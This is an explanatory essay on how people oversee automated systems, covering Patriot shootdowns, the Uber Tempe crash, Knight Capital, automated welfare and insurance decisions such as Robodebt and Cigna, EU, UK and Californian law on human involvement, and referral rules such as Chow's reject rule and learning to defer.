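The Defense Science Board found several failures behind the shootdowns. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries were poorly connected to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. The operating protocol was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

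Those numbers help explain why the trust could seem justified. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so most crews could have served through the whole war without seeing a serious error. But two of the eleven targets that Patriot fired on, or 18 percent, were friendly. An operator with a veto needs to know the 18 percent figure, because the veto matters only when the system is about to fire.

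Earlier operational tests had shown problems with Patriot's target classification, but this knowledge was not included in operator training, according to Hawley's study of the system's development, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and a reliance on rote drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

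The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but Hawley was less hopeful about what operators could do with that control. The Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He thought people are very poor at supervising this kind of automation, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

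The Board's advice is more practical for aircraft, which leave more time to decide than ballistic missiles do. A battery could require approval for aircraft and allow a veto for missiles. But that rule relies on the software to tell the two apart, and in both shootdowns the software classified an aircraft as a missile.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected friendly aircraft. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but no more came after that.

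### The test car in Tempe

A Patriot operator has to stop a machine from acting wrongly, but for the driver of an automated test car, the danger is usually that the car will do nothing.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

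| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
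| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving into the car's path.

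Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the driver a chance to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. Even a driver watching the road would have struggled to complete every step of the time budget in 1.2 seconds. In practice, the design relied on the driver to see the danger before the software recognised it.

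An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time. The estimate allows for the curve the car was leaving, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. Street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked the view.

Vasquez had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it rarely fails.

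It also found that Uber had done little to counter this. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, which would have shown them the phone. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that this braking would have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

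Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The NTSB agreed that this was her job, but also cited research showing that people do this kind of monitoring very poorly.

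When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Some taxis now drive with no one behind the wheel, though remote staff can help when a car cannot handle a situation itself.

### Limits for when there is no time to object

If the steps in the time budget take longer than T in total, better training and clearer screens may not save enough seconds to make a veto work. People then have to set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down if those limits turn out to be wrong.

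Ship defence guns work this way. The American Phalanx uses its own radar to find, track and fire at incoming missiles over roughly the last two kilometres, which a missile at 700 metres per second crosses in about three seconds. Nobody can examine a target in that time. But the crew can decide beforehand when to put the gun in automatic mode, in which directions it may fire, and how fast an object must be approaching to count as a threat. They can also order it to hold fire.

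The commander of a larger warship with the Aegis combat system chooses among sets of instructions, called doctrines, that give the system more or less autonomy against different expected threats. Michael Carey, who leads an AI association, describes this practice in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He says it suits a slow warship with a large crew better than a swarm of attack drones that may need different instructions from one street to the next.

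US policy sets similar bounds. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive also has a category for weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision in urgent defence. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief cites this category.

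Air defence forces also use graded weapons control orders, which tell every battery under a commander how freely it may fire.

| Order | What a battery may fire at | May it fire at an unidentified aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Targets it must engage in self-defence or on a direct order | No, unless one of those exceptions applies |
| Weapons tight | Targets that it has positively identified as hostile | No |
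| Weapons free | Targets that it has not positively identified as friendly | Yes |

Changing from "tight" to "free" reverses the default for an unidentified aircraft. A friendly plane with a broken transponder should be safe under "tight" but is in danger under "free". A commander might order "free" when many missiles are on the way and no friendly aircraft are in the area, then go back to "tight" before the aircraft return. These decisions take judgment, but no one has to make them within seconds.

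But the orders cannot correct a wrong classification. Even under "hold", a crew may fire in self-defence, and the crew that destroyed the Tornado fired in self-defence at what they thought was a missile.

### Drones that lose their link

A shutdown command only works if it reaches the machine. In Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts the radio link between attack drones and their operators near the front. Drones with automated terminal guidance can still complete an attack. The operator chooses a target, the drone locks on, and software steers it the rest of the way. Carey writes that the operator's role often ends at lock-on, when the drone is still hundreds of metres from its target.

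A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. That could be long enough for an operator to see a civilian approach the target and turn the drone away, if the link still works. If jamming has cut the link, the operator's command can't reach the drone, however quickly the operator reacts.

Carey goes too far in concluding that the requirement for human approval of every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". He grants that drones controlled by fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed and that deliberate approval remains possible where conditions permit. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is still rare and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. A drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator chose is also very different from one that searches for targets itself.

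Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without human approval for each interception. The case for this is strong when many drones arrive together, because people may die while an operator reviews them one by one. The risk to bystanders is probably lower than in an attack on a ground target, although debris can fall on them and the interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft.

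For drones that may lose contact, Carey wants commanders to divide the battlefield into cells and limit the drones' autonomy in each cell for a fixed period. A drone certified for the task could select certain targets in an empty area, but would have less freedom in a cell with a hospital. The drone would use its own clock and navigation to enforce these limits, so it could switch to its most restrictive mode without a radio signal when the period expired or it crossed a boundary.

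This depends on the drone locating itself accurately. If jamming has left its position uncertain by 300 metres, a boundary 200 metres from a hospital does not reliably protect the hospital. Carey would refuse certification for any area where the possible error is too large. The proposal also depends on someone knowing that the cell was empty and still is.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Financial markets have the same problem. Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so firms automatically check orders against set limits before they reach an exchange. One limit might block an order that is unusually large, priced far from the market or identical to one just sent. Another might stop all orders once the firm has too much money at risk.

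In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to have such controls. The law firm WilmerHale explains that these must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. Firms also use kill switches, which cancel outstanding orders and block new ones. Since 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

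Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked an effective automatic stop on 1 August 2012. It had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but the eighth still held an old, unused function. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's account of what followed. The new code reused a signal that activated the old function. That function split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, so the function kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that record did not reach the router that was sending the orders.

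Knight sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That is nearly 1,500 orders a second. By the end, Courthouse News reports, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short, or sold without owning, about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

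Forty-five minutes is a long time compared with 14 seconds. Knight's staff also had a warning before trading began, when an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. They had enough time to stop the system, but they did not understand what was happening and tried to repair it first.

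Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a capital threshold did not stop the orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have grown by about $148 million a minute. An automatic limit of $200 million would then have stopped trading in about a minute and a half, without anyone having to find the fault.

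### When limits no longer fit

Limits set in advance depend on assumptions about the conditions in which the system will run, so a sensible limit can become dangerous within an hour if those conditions change. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* points out that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change.

In February 1991, the US frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode near the battleship Missouri during an Iraqi missile attack. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The gun's settings did not allow for a friendly ship's chaff looking like a target, and it fired at the cloud. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

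Conditions can also change so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to reconsider the old arrangement, as happened with both Patriot and Knight. Patriot's automatic mode came from a system meant for nuclear war, but the Army used it in skies crowded with friendly aircraft. Hawley found that the operators' role had gradually shifted over 25 years from controlling the system to supervising it, while training and procedures failed to keep up. Knight's old function sat unused for years after the change that broke it.

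People can easily miss this because nothing signals that a limit has become unsuitable. If a battery has not fired for a week, its settings may be right, or it may not yet have encountered an aircraft that they would misclassify. Reviewing past actions will not show which is true. Someone also has to check the assumptions, for example by comparing the number of friendly flights in the area with the number the commander assumed when choosing the settings.

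Expiry dates help because somebody has to renew a limit or let the permission lapse. They work best where stopping does little harm. A broker can usually suspend trading for ten minutes and lose some business, although it may still have to deal with positions it already holds. If a ship's permission for automatic fire lapses during a missile attack, the crew may not live to renew it, so a commander has reason to choose a long period and accept a greater risk of outdated settings.

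## Sign-off and appeal in decisions about people

A decision about a benefit, a loan or a job can usually wait a few days, so an organisation, unlike a warship's crew, has time for one person to approve it and another to reconsider it later. Both safeguards are common, and several countries require some version of them by law. But officials who sign off on a software recommendation may have little reason to disagree with it, and most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

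### One claim, from score to appeal

Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts claims housing benefit. The agency's software might compare her form with tax and employment records, then score the risk that she is not entitled to the money. She gets 82 out of 100 because an employer reported wages that she did not list.

A rule turns the score into a recommendation, and in this agency any score above 70 produces "refuse". With a lower threshold, the agency would stop more false claims but also refuse more honest people. The official who handles the claim probably had no part in choosing the threshold.

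The official's screen shows the score, the recommendation and a short reason such as "income mismatch". The claimant's payslips, in another tab, show that her job ended before the period she is claiming for. An official who opens them will find the mistake within minutes, but it can't be noticed from the summary alone.

Agreeing takes one click. To disagree, the official has to write a justification and perhaps get a supervisor's approval. Suppose the official works 450 minutes a day and must finish 60 claims, and that agreeing takes 5 minutes in all while an override takes 25. The number of overrides, x, then has to satisfy

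25x + 5(60 − x) ≤ 450

which gives x ≤ 7.5. The official can override the software seven times a day and still meet the target. If 15 of the 60 recommendations are wrong, at least eight will go through or the official will fall behind.

Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to agree with the software. If an official pays a claim that the software flagged and it turns out to be fraudulent, there is a record that the official ignored a warning. A wrong refusal may never be discovered. If it is, the official can blame the score, although the agency can just as easily blame the official. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a faulty system and so helps to keep it running.

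They also cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system must understand it adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The housing official formally has the power to intervene, but the daily target makes it hard to use.

If the official clicks "refuse", the woman gets a letter explaining how to ask for a reconsideration, often by another official in the same agency. If that fails, she may be able to go to an independent tribunal. She now has to work out what the software got wrong, find the payslips again and wait, perhaps for months, without the money.

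### Polish clerks and Cigna's doctors

In 2014 Poland's labour offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A clerk asked the job seeker 24 standard questions and entered the answers. Software then calculated the profile, which the clerk could change. People in the third profile, whom the software placed furthest from the labour market, had access to very few programmes.

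The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks overrode the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. The explanations for this included lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was more objective. A low override rate would be fine if the profiles were nearly always right, but none of these explanations depends on whether a particular profile was right. The figure may understate the clerks' influence a little, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could enter a different answer, which would not count as an override.

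Job seekers had no proper way to appeal against a profile, so the clerk was also the main protection against mistakes. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set the rules for profiling in a statute. The government abandoned the system the following year.

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on rejected claims. Its PxDx system compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and if they did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to be rejected. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

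At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors submitted rejections in batches without opening patients' files. If so, nobody reviewed the claims individually, and the average doesn't measure how long a review took.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it covered common and fairly inexpensive procedures, and that it ran after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it. This is a reasonable argument that the stakes were lower than "insurer denies care" suggests, although some patients would have received a bill. But Cigna's response does not explain why the process needed doctors. Software can compare two codes without one. A doctor's training matters when something in the patient's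 record justifies a test that the diagnosis code does not, and the doctor has to open the record to find it.

### Child welfare staff who overrode faulty scores

At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener takes down each report of possible abuse or neglect and looks up the family's records. Since 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from the home within two years. Screeners and their supervisors then decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

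After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault led to errors in some of the model's input data, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that staff were more likely to override the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

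The screeners probably did this well because they knew things the score did not reflect. They had heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look at the family's history themselves. Baum and Laux distinguish people who judge independently of a system from people who judge through it. A screener who has just spoken to a worried teacher is closer to the first group. A doctor who sees only a list of mismatched codes can hardly form an independent view.

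The study shows that staff resisted miscalculated scores, though they did not catch every one. It does not show that they made the right decision about each child, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Three cases from different countries and services also cannot establish which difference mattered most, since the Polish clerks also met the people they profiled and still changed almost nothing. Time, the difficulty of overriding a score and the reviewer's own information all plausibly contribute.

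### What the law counts as human involvement

Many laws treat a decision differently if a person took part in it, so they need a way to distinguish real involvement from a mere signature. These were the main rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | What counts as human involvement | What the affected person can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | Review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, according to regulators' guidelines | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, where a contract or consent permits automation | In force; changes under negotiation |
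| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
| California: SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | A person corroborates the software's output, if the employer relied primarily on it | Request a description of the data used about them | Signed in September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |

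Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

The GDPR's protections for decisions based "solely" on automated processing give organisations a reason to add a person, however little that person does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the people affected may then lose those protections and learn very little about what the human contributed. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone who considers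 all the relevant data.

Uber closed drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained their qualifications and knowledge.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a different way around Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held about her, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers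 made the actual decisions.

If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

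The ruling closes part of the loophole that Wilson and colleagues describe. Article 22 now applies to a score even when a bank employee signs each refusal, if the employee nearly always follows the score. Regulators can measure how often the employee departs from it, but the ruling did not set a threshold. A bank that ignored one low score in five could argue that the score was only one factor among several. The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, which matters when most people do not know that a score decided their case.

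The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the group welcomed a text from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, that appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a final text.

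Britain has gone further with its 2025 Act, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards in the table. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can add detail by regulation. British companies therefore have less need for a nominal reviewer, because they can often automate openly. Whether people are better off depends a lot on whether they use their right to contest decisions, because often nobody will have examined the decision before it reaches them.

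California's law covers less but is more specific about what the reviewer does. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (*SB 947*, 2026, enacted text as copied by the bill tracker GovBuddy). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or cannot corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the output. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

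Corroboration is a better standard than approval because it requires a reason to believe the output. But the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a faulty scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A manager who checks the scanner data will find that it supports the recommendation. Asking the worker's supervisor might reveal the fault, but the law does not require the manager to do so. The worker is legally entitled to a description of her data and the contact details of someone who can tell her more, but not to a fresh decision.

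The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation to test the term's meaning. An employer could say that a score of 30 out of 100 merely drew a manager's attention to a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting, HR Dive reported, that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The narrower law may therefore exclude many gig drivers, who are among the workers most exposed to dismissal by software.

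### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Review on request has an advantage over sign-off because the person who complains often knows something that the software and the official missed, as the woman in the housing case knows when her job ended. Appeals also let reviewers concentrate on cases where someone thinks there is a mistake, so an organisation can spend an hour on each.

Online platforms remove or restrict far too many posts for people to approve each one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires human oversight when users appeal. A platform must generally give the user a reason when it takes down a post or suspends an account. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software may help handle the complaint but cannot decide it alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified dispute body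 outside the platform, whose decision does not bind the platform. The user can also go to court.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems from 2024 to mid-2025, and the platforms reversed roughly 30 percent of them. Those nearly 50 million reversals suggest that the complaints do a lot of good, but users contested only a tiny share of the many billions of decisions the platforms made in that period.

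American health insurance has better figures on how many people appeal. The health research organisation KFF compiled the 2023 figures below, which cover refusals of all kinds, whether or not software played a part.

| Type of refusal | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least in part | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for older people | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
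| Claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |

It is tempting to conclude from the first row that about four in five refusals were wrong. But the figures say almost nothing about the 88.3 percent that nobody appealed. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and s the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a sound decision, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

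a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

For Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were wrong is between 9.6 and 97.9 percent. The lower figure assumes that all uncontested refusals were right, and the upper that all were wrong.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the direction of the bias is hard to guess. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, which would make the uncontested refusals more likely to be correct on average. They are also more likely to appeal if they have a helpful doctor, good English and some free time, none of which makes the original refusal more likely to be wrong. A successful appeal may not reveal an error, because some succeed on documents the insurer did not have the first time. To find out how many uncontested refusals were wrong, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of them.

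Small losses are especially likely to go uncorrected. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a patient $200, the patient thinks the chance of winning is one in two, and an appeal would take six hours that the patient values at $20 each. The expected gain is $100 and the cost is $120, so the patient pays the bill. An insurer that wrongly refuses 100,000 such claims gains $20 million, less whatever it returns on appeal. According to ProPublica, when Cigna considered adding one nerve test to its automatic rejections, it estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. Appeals can therefore be rare even if the refusals are wrong, and a manager who assumes that patients who don't appeal are satisfied will see no reason to change anything.

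### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the people affected to find its mistakes. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Before the scheme, when the income a recipient had reported did not match tax records, staff at the welfare agency looked into the case and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work.

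Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the income in the tax records evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job, went on benefits for the second half and correctly reported no income. The software would spread the year's A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and treat the student as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

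The agency then wrote to the student asking for an explanation. Someone who had kept payslips from years earlier could correct the figures online. If the student did not reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the agency used the average and demanded repayment. It could pass the debt to private collectors or take the money from a tax refund. Recipients now had to find evidence against a debt, whereas the agency previously had to find evidence for it.

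Removing the staff checks let the agency start about 20,000 cases a week, roughly the number it had previously reviewed in a year. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Some people appealed, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. That reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. It accepted the results for the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income.

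The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and in 2023 it called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

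## Sending only the hard cases to a person

An appeal happens only if someone complains, whereas under referral the system picks out the cases that need a person, before any decision takes effect. Reviewers then have time to look at each case properly, but they see only the ones the system marks as uncertain.

### From score to queue

Suppose a company uses software to check incoming invoices. The software compares each invoice with the company's orders and delivery notes, then scores the two possible answers, "pay" and "reject". It uses the scores to estimate its chance of error. If "pay" gets 96 percent and "reject" gets 4, the estimated chance of error is 4 percent.

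The company has set a threshold, say 5 percent. Below it, the software pays or rejects the invoice and nobody looks. Above it, the invoice waits in a queue for a clerk to decide. The company can later use the clerk's decisions to retrain the software.

This relies on the estimate being well calibrated. Of the invoices with an estimated 4 percent chance of error, about four in 100 should turn out to be wrong. Engineers can test this on old invoices with known answers.

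A clerk with 20 doubtful invoices a day can phone the supplier about each one, which would be impossible with 2,000. People may also prefer to check only the doubtful cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. These were participants' impressions, so we can't conclude from them which approach catches more errors.

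### Where to set the threshold

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably, at a fixed penalty. The best policy is to reject whenever the expected loss from acting is greater than that penalty.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case with two possible answers, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The machine should act only if it gives one of the answers more than an 80 percent chance. It should act whether that chance is 88 or 96 percent, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly around the threshold. If they are badly wrong there, the rule can fail. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites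 work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates contained significant errors.

A fixed cost does not allow for mistakes by the person who takes over. To include them, let q be the machine's chance of error on a particular case, h the person's error rate, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is qL. If a person decides, the company pays c and still loses L with probability h. Referral is therefore cheaper when

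qL > c + hL

and dividing both sides by L gives

q > h + c/L

Suppose the clerk gets 3 percent of invoices wrong and a review costs $20.

| Loss from a wrong decision (L) | Review cost as a share of the loss (c/L) | Refer if the machine's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 23% |
| $1,000 | 2% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | about 3% |

If the software is equally likely to be wrong about two invoices, it should pay the small one and refer the large one to the clerk. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows this by letting the rejection cost differ from case to case. If a mistake would cost only $20, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the clerk should never see the invoice.

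As the stakes rise, the threshold falls towards h but never goes below it. Suppose the machine has a 2 percent chance of error on a $100,000 invoice. The expected loss is $2,000 if the machine decides and $3,020 if the clerk does, because the clerk is more likely to make a mistake. By this calculation, the largest payments should go to a person only if the person is more accurate on them, though many people would expect them to go to one automatically. There may be other reasons to want a person to decide.

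In the formula, h should be the clerk's error rate on the cases the software would refer, with the software's output on the screen. Few organisations are likely to have measured this rate. A clerk who errs on 3 percent of all invoices may err on 25 percent of the difficult ones, which are the ones in the queue. Raising h from 3 to 25 percent raises the threshold for a $1,000 loss from 5 percent to 27, so a company that used the overall figure would refer many invoices that its software handles better. But a clerk who sees the software's answer and has information the software lacks may do better than either would alone.

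### Learning to defer

Chow's rule looks for cases where the machine is weak. Ideally, a company would also know where its staff are strong. Suppose the software errs on 10 percent of faded scans and the clerk errs on 20 percent of them, because neither can make out the figures and the software has seen more examples. On invoices for building work, the software errs on 8 percent and the clerk on 1 percent, because the clerk can phone the site. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a review $20, the expected losses are:

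| Type of invoice | Machine decides | Clerk decides |
|---|---|---|
| Faded scan | $100 | $220 |
| Building work | $80 | $30 |

A system that refers whatever it is least sure of would send the faded scans first, which is the wrong way round.

In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a remedy called learning to defer. During training, their model can either answer or pass the case to a human decision-maker. If it passes the case on, any mistake the decision-maker would have made counts against the model. The model therefore learns to keep cases that people get wrong and pass on those they get right. In experiments on data about criminal reoffending and health, this made the combined decisions more accurate or fairer, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. But the decision-makers were simulated, so the experiments could not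 show how real staff would respond to regularly receiving referred cases.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, and training rewards deferring only on examples that the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this approaches the best possible rule. Ignoring the cost of review, that rule is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. In the notation above, the error rate h becomes h(x), which depends on the case x, and the machine refers the case when q(x) > h(x) + c/L.

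Learning h(x) requires records of what people decided on many cases with known answers. The original methods needed every expert to have judged every training example, which is expensive. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), by Cuong Nguyen, Thanh-Toan Do and Gustavo Carneiro, presents a method that can train on incomplete records and lets the organisation control how much work goes to each expert and to the machine. Without that control, a model could learn to send nearly every case to one excellent clerk.

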